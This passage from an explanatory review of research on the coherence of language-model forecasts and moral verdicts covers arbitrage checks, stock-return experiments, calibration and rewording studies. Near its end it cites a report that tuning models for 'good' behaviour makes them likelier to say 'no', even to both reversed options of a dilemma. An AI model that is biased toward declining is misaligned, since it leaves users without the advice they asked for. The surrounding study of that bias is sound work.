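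Most of the checks need two or more related questions, but random combinations can be absurd, such as a question about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. The researchers therefore used a language model to rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the highest-rated ones. GPT-4o wrote the combined questions, and a further step rejected sets with faulty logic. For example, "at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the world's population could fall below 6 billion.

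Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, one question at a time. The researchers then kept only the forecasters, at most 14, whose Brier scores were no worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They dropped the rest because including very weak forecasters would have exaggerated the link between coherence and accuracy.

The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency, measured as arbitrage profit, and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether someone who answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

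| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News | 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
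| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Separate parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
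| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check was the best predictor of accuracy overall. A forecaster who gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 60% chance of raising taxes if it wins, must give a 30% chance to both happening. Violations of this rule predicted poor accuracy on both sets of questions. Violations of negation, the simplest check, predicted poor accuracy on one set but were associated with better accuracy on the other.

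Hedging may explain part of this pattern. A forecaster who stays close to 50% will easily pass the negation check but will not be very accurate. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations were the three that a forecaster who always answers 50% would fail. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where the check on separate parts had a correlation of 0.20.

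The conditional check may also detect whether a model understands "if" questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because the models partly misunderstood the task. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions in November 2026.

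These correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.49 among 14 forecasters has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81. The interval for negation on the news questions also includes zero, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance. For the conditional check on the questions from forecasting sites, the interval is 0.76 to 0.97. All these intervals are too narrow, because the formula counts the same model run in two ways as two independent forecasters.

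The correlations depend partly on how inconsistency is measured. Paleka and colleagues also used a statistical measure that compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster who runs a limited number of simulations. With this measure, the overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. For the expected-evidence check on questions from forecasting sites, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.77 for the same forecasts.

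### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also built a benchmark of 900 questions about events before January 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They combined the questions into 3,000 sets, 300 for each check. Researchers can use these sets to test a model's consistency now, years before anyone can grade its forecasts.

The researchers tested one forecaster on it, GPT-4o with written reasoning. It failed 66% of the conditional checks, 49% of the negation checks and 7% of the consequence checks, counting an arbitrage profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. These rates show that its long-range forecasts contained many errors, but they don't measure how accurate those forecasts were overall.

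An ordinary benchmark loses its value if the answers leak into a model's training data, but this one has no answers to leak. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in future versions. When the outcomes are known in 2028, researchers will be able to test whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years, but only if they have recorded forecasts from many models by then.

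### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar compared newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 stock-days. They gave the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name.

The four ranges for the next day's return can be combined into 16 events. Removing the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

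The models differed widely in coherence, with average arbitrage profits ranging from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model's largest error is at least as big as the profit, so on an average stock-day at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points or more. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that.

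Brier scores varied far less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Daily stock returns are so hard to predict that forecasters have little room to excel. If the scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would score about 0.205. The coherence and accuracy rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. A tester can therefore rank models by coherence with much less data, but a clear difference in coherence doesn't imply a clear difference in accuracy. For most pairs, the experiment couldn't show which model forecast better.

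Some of the models may have been trained on data from the period they were forecasting, which could inflate their accuracy scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks make results on past events hard to trust. Here a leak could also strengthen the correlation between coherence and accuracy, because a model that had memorized the outcome would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. Hiding the companies' names made it harder for models to use memorized outcomes, and Brier scores near 0.2 suggest that no model did so much. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the first trading day in the test, so a leak could not have affected its score.

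FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, found a similar link among nine AI agents on its own benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.85. It measured how far each agent's forecasts had to move to become consistent. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate and needed the smallest change, 0.96 points per question, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate and needed the largest, 2.04 points.

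### Returns two, five and ten years ahead

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns that nobody yet knows. They asked for the probabilities that a stock's one-day return would fall in the same ranges on the first trading day after the second, fifth or tenth anniversary of the original date, assuming that the stock was still listed.

The average arbitrage profit was 0.0080 for forecasts two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten, compared with 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts. The differences between the three longer periods could be due to chance. The longer instructions may have caused some of the increase over next-day forecasts, since the researchers found that changes in wording alone could affect coherence. The experiment couldn't test whether coherence predicts accuracy ten years ahead as it does for the next day.

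### Changing the way of asking

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. In one, Andrews and Sarkar added a remark that should have made no difference, such as a mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven remarks made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The profit rose most when the remark expressed optimism about the stock or when the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

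A suggested number can make a model's answers contradict each other if it pulls them all toward itself. Suppose a model would give 30% to an event and 70% to its negation, but a person's hunch of 70% moves each answer a fifth of the way toward that number. The answers become 38% and 70%, which add up to 108%. The hunch might be weak evidence about one of the events, but it can't make both more likely.

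Useful information didn't always make the forecasts more coherent either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range did, perhaps because every conversation then started from the same figures. Telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. Revealing the company's name made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company reduced coherence further. A headline might still make a forecast more accurate, so lower coherence alone is no reason to withhold it.

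Questions linking several events exposed more contradictions. For two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Adding any questions is likely to raise the profit somewhat, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Profits were higher in sets where the combined events added up to one of the single events than in sets with looser connections, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

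Asking each question five times and averaging the answers helped only a little. In 95% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability every time, so there was hardly any random variation to remove. Most of the contradictions were between answers that stayed the same when the question was repeated.

Asking about all 14 events in one conversation worked far better, reducing the arbitrage profit almost to zero, about what rounding would cause.

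### Joint and separate questions

Andrews and Sarkar think this result shows that models may be able to forecast more coherently when prompted to consider related events together. They suggest that training could encourage a model to do this even when a user asks only one question.

But a model can also make a full list coherent with simple arithmetic. It can choose any four probabilities that add up to 100%, one for each range, and fill in the other ten answers by addition. The list will be coherent even if those four probabilities are poor forecasts. People can do this too. In the moon-landing experiments, students who were guessing could make adjacent answers add up.

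The results for pairs of questions fit the arithmetic explanation. Asking the model about an event and its negation together, where the two answers obviously had to add up to 100%, reduced incoherence, but asking about two more loosely related events together increased it.

Both explanations can be true. A person who works out a full set of probabilities before answering is also doing arithmetic, and we would normally say they have a coherent view. It matters more whether the same probabilities reappear elsewhere. A tester could ask for the full list several times, in different orders and with irrelevant remarks added, and compare the results with the separate answers. If a comment about a phone battery shifted the whole list, each version might be perfectly coherent even though the model had no settled view of the stock.

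Some philosophers would question whether a model can have such a view. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that norms of logical consistency make sense for some language models, but finds it harder to define their degrees of belief. A model's internal probabilities concern the next piece of text, not whether a claim is true. A tester can avoid this problem by asking only whether the stated forecasts are reliable.

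Separate conversations are the better test for that purpose because they are closer to ordinary use. Most people ask about the one event they care about and never see the other 13 answers.

### Capability as a common cause

More capable models may be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions. Coherence could then predict accuracy without adding any information beyond a general exam score.

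Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten checks together. With so few forecasters, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The conditional check correlated clearly more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did, at 0.92 and 0.71, but it was one of the best of ten checks, and its correlations would probably be lower in a new study.

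Taken at face value, the exam scores can't explain the whole link. A common cause fully explains a correlation only if the product of its correlations with the two quantities equals that correlation. The exam's correlation with the Brier score was 0.55, so the product can't exceed 0.55, which is less than the 0.62 to be explained. But one multiple-choice exam is a rough measure of general ability, and a better measure might explain more.

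*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that coherence rises with capability. The researchers tested whether models change their probabilities by the right amount when they receive evidence. In one example, they compared a model's probabilities for Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the next words after "My favourite author is". They then added that the speaker prefers social observers and compared the probabilities again.

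For two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is how far the model updated on the evidence, and the right side is how far it should have updated, given the probability it assigns to the evidence under each option. The researchers calculated both sides for 6,460 combinations and used the correlation between them as a coherence score. A version of GPT-2 with 140 million parameters scored 0.48, and a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion scored 0.74. Across all the models, the score correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose significantly with results on four of six capability tests.

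This score is lenient. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect 1, and all the models tended to move too little. They were also small by current standards and had no training as assistants, so the trend may not continue in the systems people use.

The stock experiment provides some evidence that capability isn't the only cause. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, although the others included newer and far more capable ones such as Claude Opus 5. Given the rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B must have ranked seventh or higher in accuracy. Forecasting anonymous stock returns may depend less on general ability than on sticking to sensible frequencies, which would make a model both coherent and fairly accurate.

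Contradictions also harm accuracy directly, whatever causes them. Mistral's average arbitrage profit of about 0.2 implies that moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones would have reduced the total squared error by at least 0.2² = 0.04 per stock-day. Averaged over 14 events, that improves the Brier score by at least about 0.003, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the most and least accurate models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is negligible.

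*Latent Coherence* (2026) found that large contradictions were a sign of inaccurate answers within each of seven leading models. Differences in capability between models can't explain this result, because it compares answers from the same model.

If capability improves both coherence and accuracy, the more coherent of two models is still likely to be the more accurate, which is enough for someone who only wants to choose between them. The cause of the correlation matters much more to a developer who hopes to improve forecasts by removing contradictions, because removing them may not make the model more capable. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

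### Whether the link will hold for stronger models

Paleka and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their results apply to future models, but they expect the link between consistency and accuracy to extend to better forecasters and longer time spans. They argue that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world.

The link has held so far, even in the 2026 comparisons, which came nearly two years later and included much stronger models. But they also included weak ones, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. Among a few leading models of similar ability, coherence may be a much poorer guide to accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar add that they tested only stock returns and that a different way of asking might change how the models rank. An irrelevant remark made one model's forecasts about ten times less coherent, so a ranking based on a single style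 of question could be misleading.

As models improve, they may stop making the careless errors that cause contradictions but keep mistaken assumptions that affect all their answers in the same way. Differences in accuracy between models would then depend mostly on errors that consistency checks can't detect. Training models to pass the checks could weaken the link between consistency and accuracy sooner, because a model could learn to make its answers consistent without learning more about the world.

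For now, people can still check the link between coherence and accuracy on short-range questions, where outcomes arrive quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. If the bots pull ahead, outcomes will still show which of them forecast best on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

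## Does a contradiction show which answers are wrong?

Someone who catches a model contradicting itself wants to know whether to discard an answer, and which one. Comparisons between models can't settle this, but researchers can study it with questions whose exact answers they know. They score the model on each question for coherence, without using the known answer, and then for accuracy.

### Two routes to one probability

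In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash did this with seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model usually had to infer a hidden fact from a short set of records. In one item, three news sources had reported on whether an invented textile plant would close by the end of the year. Careful sources were right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model had to judge from past reports which kind each source was.

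Potash asked for the probability of closure in one conversation. In four others, he asked how likely one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, was to be careful, how likely it was to be careless, and how likely the plant was to close in each case. The law of total probability connects the five answers:

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

The correct values on the right are 0.258, 0.114, 0.742 and 0.374, which give 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307, the same as the correct direct answer. A model that gave those four values but answered 0.40 when asked directly would contradict itself.

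Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. On this scale, the gap between 0.40 and 0.307 is 0.41. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 equals about 2.5 percentage points.

Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.08 (1.5 percentage points), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 (6.1 percentage points).

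Simpler checks found almost no inconsistency. The probabilities that a model gave to the hidden possibilities typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, so a tester who checked only that sum would have passed all seven models. Gaps were also tiny on items that stated every number and involved a single source or fault. They were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on those items.

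### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A gap may appear with only one phrasing, so Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose one model's gaps on the three wordings are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and another's are +0.3, +0.3 and +0.2. Ignoring sign, both models' gaps average 0.27. With signs kept, the first model's gaps average to zero, so they were only rewording noise. The second model's still average 0.27, which is persistent incoherence.

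Three wordings are too few to cancel all the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of three gaps will typically be about 0.5/√3 = 0.29 away from zero, even for a model with no persistent incoherence. Potash subtracted this remainder:

(persistent incoherence)² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − (rewording noise)² / 3

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
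|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

GLM and Gemini had the same average gap and almost the same amount of noise, but GLM's gaps were scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's were scattered around some other value. Averaging over several ways of asking should therefore bring the answers from GLM's two routes closer together, but Gemini's would still contradict each other. The evidence for this difference is thin because the estimates come from only 57 items and the two intervals overlap.

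DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is higher than its average gap because squaring the gaps gives extra weight to large ones, and DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently far off on a few. In most models, persistent incoherence varied from item to item instead of shifting every answer in the same direction, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

### Larger gaps, larger errors

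Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. The rank correlation between the gap and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Calculating the gap doesn't require the correct answer, so a user could use it to decide which answers to check.

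Part of this link follows from arithmetic. If two answers are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5, much as the arbitrage profit sets a minimum error for a set of forecasts. But all of that error could be in the rebuilt answer, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the direct answers were worse. Hard questions probably explain some of it, because they lead to both errors and contradictions.

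A small gap was less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap of 0.1 or less in 94 of 130 comparisons, but its direct answers in those cases were off by 0.25 on average, which is about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Vague records account for some of this error. If a model takes "usually" to mean 70% when the item was built using 80%, its answers can all shift together and remain coherent.

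More consistent models can even be more prone to certain kinds of mistakes. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after allowing for the models' benchmark scores.

The length of a model's reasoning didn't predict its coherence. The two most coherent models wrote about 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek came third with 16,900, and Grok, GLM and Gemini ranked lower with 4,400 to 7,200. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wordings that led to longer reasoning had neither larger nor smaller gaps. Leela did contradict itself less when it searched for longer, but Potash ran each language model at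 only one effort setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether raising that setting would make a language model more coherent.

### Contradictions and confidence

Contradictions and errors are similarly linked on general-knowledge questions. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) had models answer a question, suggest alternative answers, and give their confidence in each answer separately. If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 100%.

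One question was how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is three. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered two with 100% confidence. Asked separately about other numbers, it was also 100% confident in one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine, and 80% confident in five and ten.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin think that a model with little information about a topic tends to accept whatever claim is in the question. If so, the total would be higher when the model is guessing. On 1,000 trivia questions, a small Qwen model's average total was higher when its main answer was wrong. But the totals for right and wrong answers overlapped a lot, with many wrong answers near zero and many right ones above 100%.

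The researchers then divided the confidence in each main answer by the total, after adjusting for overlapping alternatives. In the Mufti example, this lowers the confidence from 100% to about 10%. On a set of difficult factual questions, it reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.547 to 0.164. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

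Any method that lowered GPT-4.1's confidence would have reduced this error, because the model was badly overconfident. But dividing by the totals also improved the ranking of the answers, which lowering every confidence by the same proportion would not have done. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 64% to 73%. The method still doesn't identify the correct answer. For the Mufti question, it would give both "two" and "three" a confidence of about 10%.

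A contradiction is most useful when the model's confidence gives no reason to doubt its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, by asking whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by an average of 0.142 when Jev was unsure about the label and 0.018 when it was most confident. Its contradictions therefore mostly occurred where a user already had reason for doubt.

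Li and colleagues used the probabilities Qwen gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. These probabilities missed by about 0.3 whether or not the model was confident. When the researchers asked Qwen to write out its probabilities instead, the average miss fell from 0.293 to 0.122, so part of the contradiction came from how they obtained the numbers.

Good calibration doesn't rule out contradictions. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it would give 60% to each of two answers that can't both be right.

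*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) looked for contradictions in the confidence of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the second step alone, such as where that director, now named, was born. This single-step question is logically easier, so the model should be at least as confident about it.

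The researchers asked each question 16 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. This was the best calibrated of their three measures, though still far from perfect. The model was less confident on the easier question in 31% of cases. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the rate was only 4.9%, but mainly because nearly all the numbers were close to 100%.

Some of the 31% may come from false beliefs rather than incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Smith directed the film, and knows where Smith was born. It will answer the full question confidently. If the tester then reveals that Jones was the director, and the model knows little about Jones, its confidence should fall. The model would fail the check despite being coherent, and the tester could expose its mistake only by knowing who the director was. With 16 answers per question, some of the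 failures will also be due to chance.

### Which answer to believe

Potash found no general rule for whether the direct or the rebuilt answer is better when the two disagree. The table covers contradictions with a gap above 0.5. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had only two and four such contradictions, respectively. Errors are in log-odds.

| Model | Large contradictions | Error of direct answer | Error of rebuilt answer | Rebuilt answer closer to the truth |
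|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Gemini's rebuilt answers were usually better and Haiku's were usually worse, but the samples are small. Gemini's 64% is 16 cases out of 25, which could easily be chance. Even a real tendency would be useful only to someone who had already measured it on questions with known answers.

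A tendency can also mislead in a particular case. One of Potash's items gave records of 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. He asked for the chance that a battery picked at random would keep more than 80% of its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly (132 out of 196). But most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better.

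The correct method weights each line by its share of all the batteries:

0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

DeepSeek gave all four of these numbers correctly when asked for them separately, so its rebuilt answer was right and its direct answer was wrong. But in DeepSeek's large contradictions, the rebuilt answer was usually worse than the direct one.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026), a study of sorting tasks, also found that the better route varied. It compared Jev with Laya, an openly available system, on 2,500 short texts such as customer requests and voice commands. Each system first chose directly from up to 150 specific labels, then gave probabilities for the broad categories and for the labels within each category. Multiplying each label's probability within its category by the category's probability gave a rebuilt probability for that label.

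On the customer requests, switching from the direct answers to the rebuilt ones cut Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. Contradictions were still a weak sign of error, because in five of the six combinations of system and dataset, the two routes disagreed more when the direct answer was wrong.

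The correct label for the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" is "distance", which falls within the broad category "numeric". When choosing directly, Laya gave "sport" 94% and "distance" 0.01%. But it gave "numeric" 97% and, assuming the answer was numeric, gave "distance" 98%. Multiplying these two figures gives a rebuilt probability of 95% for "distance".

The opposite happened when a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill. When choosing directly, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. The dataset puts that label under "banking", but Jev rated "utility" the most likely broad category and gave "banking" a probability of zero. The rebuilt probability of the correct label was therefore also zero.

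As Joy notes, the everyday meaning of "utility" can conflict with the dataset's categories. Jev saw only the names of the broad categories, so it could not know that "pay bill" belonged under "banking". A contradiction like this may show only that the system and the dataset group requests differently. Part of Laya's disagreement may also be noise, because shuffling the options changed its direct choice in more than 60% of comparisons.

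Li and colleagues found a way to trace some contradictions to one kind of statement without knowing the correct answers. Exactly one of three labels applied to each of their texts. A coherent system's probabilities for the three statements "the label is X" must therefore average 1/3, and its probabilities for "the label is not X" must average 2/3, whichever label is correct. Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.674, so its contradictions came mainly from overrating the positive statements. Qwen's next-word probabilities averaged about 0.24 and 0.50, which is too low for both kinds of statement.

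This method finds a bias in a type of question but doesn't identify errors in particular answers. If Jev gives a label 0.7 and its negation 0.4, the 0.7 is more likely to be the mistake, but the label may still be correct.

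## Moral verdicts under rewording and changes of viewpoint

Potash knew the correct probabilities, so he could measure how far each model's answers were from them. Nobody can do this for a moral dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree, but a tester can still reword the dilemma, or describe it from another point of view, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Scoring the rules behind the answers

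Moral advice usually comes as free text, which makes contradictions hard to count, because two answers can agree in entirely different words or disagree because of a single "not". In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by comparing the principles behind the answers. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, then put the paraphrases to 11 models. A language model summarised each answer as a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong, and software measured how much the rules for each question differed in meaning.

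Leaving aside small differences between two versions of the paper, the score for a question is

score = 1 − D × H / log n

Here n is the number of rules, D is the average distance between them, and H is the entropy of the distances, which measures how evenly they are spread. If every rule is equally far from the others, H equals log n and the score is 1 − D. Five rules all 0.4 apart would score 0.6, and five identical rules would score 1.

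The highest score was 0.681 for the answers and 0.575 for the rules. An early version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), reports a score of 0.860 for the paraphrased questions when compared with each other, so the answers varied more than the questions did. The answer scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are swapped between the two versions, so it is unclear which model was more consistent.

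A low score doesn't prove a contradiction, because a person can hold two rules that are far apart in meaning, such as "keep your promises" and "be kind to strangers." When people judged whether pairs of answers to 500 of the questions meant the same thing, their judgments correlated at 0.59 with the score for the rules, so the score captures only part of what people mean by consistency.

Bonagiri and colleagues also looked for a link between consistency and accuracy. This required tests with answer keys, so instead of moral questions they used one test about common misconceptions and one about how everyday situations are likely to continue. They found no significant correlation across nine models and concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent problems, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Their published scores give correlations of 0.28 and 0.62, but with only nine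 models a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant. The results are compatible with no link, but also with one as strong as Paleka and colleagues found among forecasters.

### Small edits and new narrators

More recent studies ask models to choose a verdict from a fixed list, so testers can count how often the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say they needed more information.

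Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Three were small edits, such as removing an inessential sentence or mentioning the weather, two changed the narration, and six added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

The table shows how often the new verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original text. The last column shows how often a model's three verdicts on identical text were not all the same.

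| Model | Small edits | New narration | Persuasive remarks | Identical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is mostly within the models' own run-to-run noise. For GPT-4.1 this is doubtful, since small edits changed its verdict nearly twice as often as its runs on identical text disagreed. The comparison is also generous to all four models. The last column counts any disagreement among three runs, which is more likely than a single new run differing from the majority.

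Changing the narration clearly had a larger effect than noise, but the 24.3% combines two different changes. One version described the events in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", and 27.3% of verdicts changed. The other kept the first person and only removed the forum's language, ending with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's cruder question, and 21.3% of verdicts still changed. Switching to the third person therefore seems to add only about six percentage points to the effect of removing the forum's language.

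The models also received different instructions with each version. They chose from the forum's own labels, such as "Everyone Sucks Here", for the original posts and from neutral labels for the rewritten ones. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to the labels rather than the stories.

Changing only the instructions can change a verdict. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. These rates look as high as those for new narration, but the samples differ. The 100 dilemmas were split equally among four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

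Verdicts that blamed both sides or neither were the least stable. Their exact rates of change are uncertain, because the paper's figures imply that at least 18% of all verdicts changed, but it reports 12.4% overall. It still makes sense that these verdicts were the least stable, since a small change to the text is more likely to alter the verdict in a close case. Verdicts were also more likely to change when the model had given inconsistent answers on the original text.

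In one close case, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the rewritten version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across the study, such statements of innocence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

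When the researchers gave the models only the story and didn't ask for a verdict, the replies were mostly supportive advice. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. The researchers used another model to sort these replies into the five categories, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time. It was much better at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is probably real.

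### Answering "no" to both questions

Some rewordings reverse a question, so a consistent adviser has to reverse the answer. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Someone who answers "no" to both has advised against both available options.

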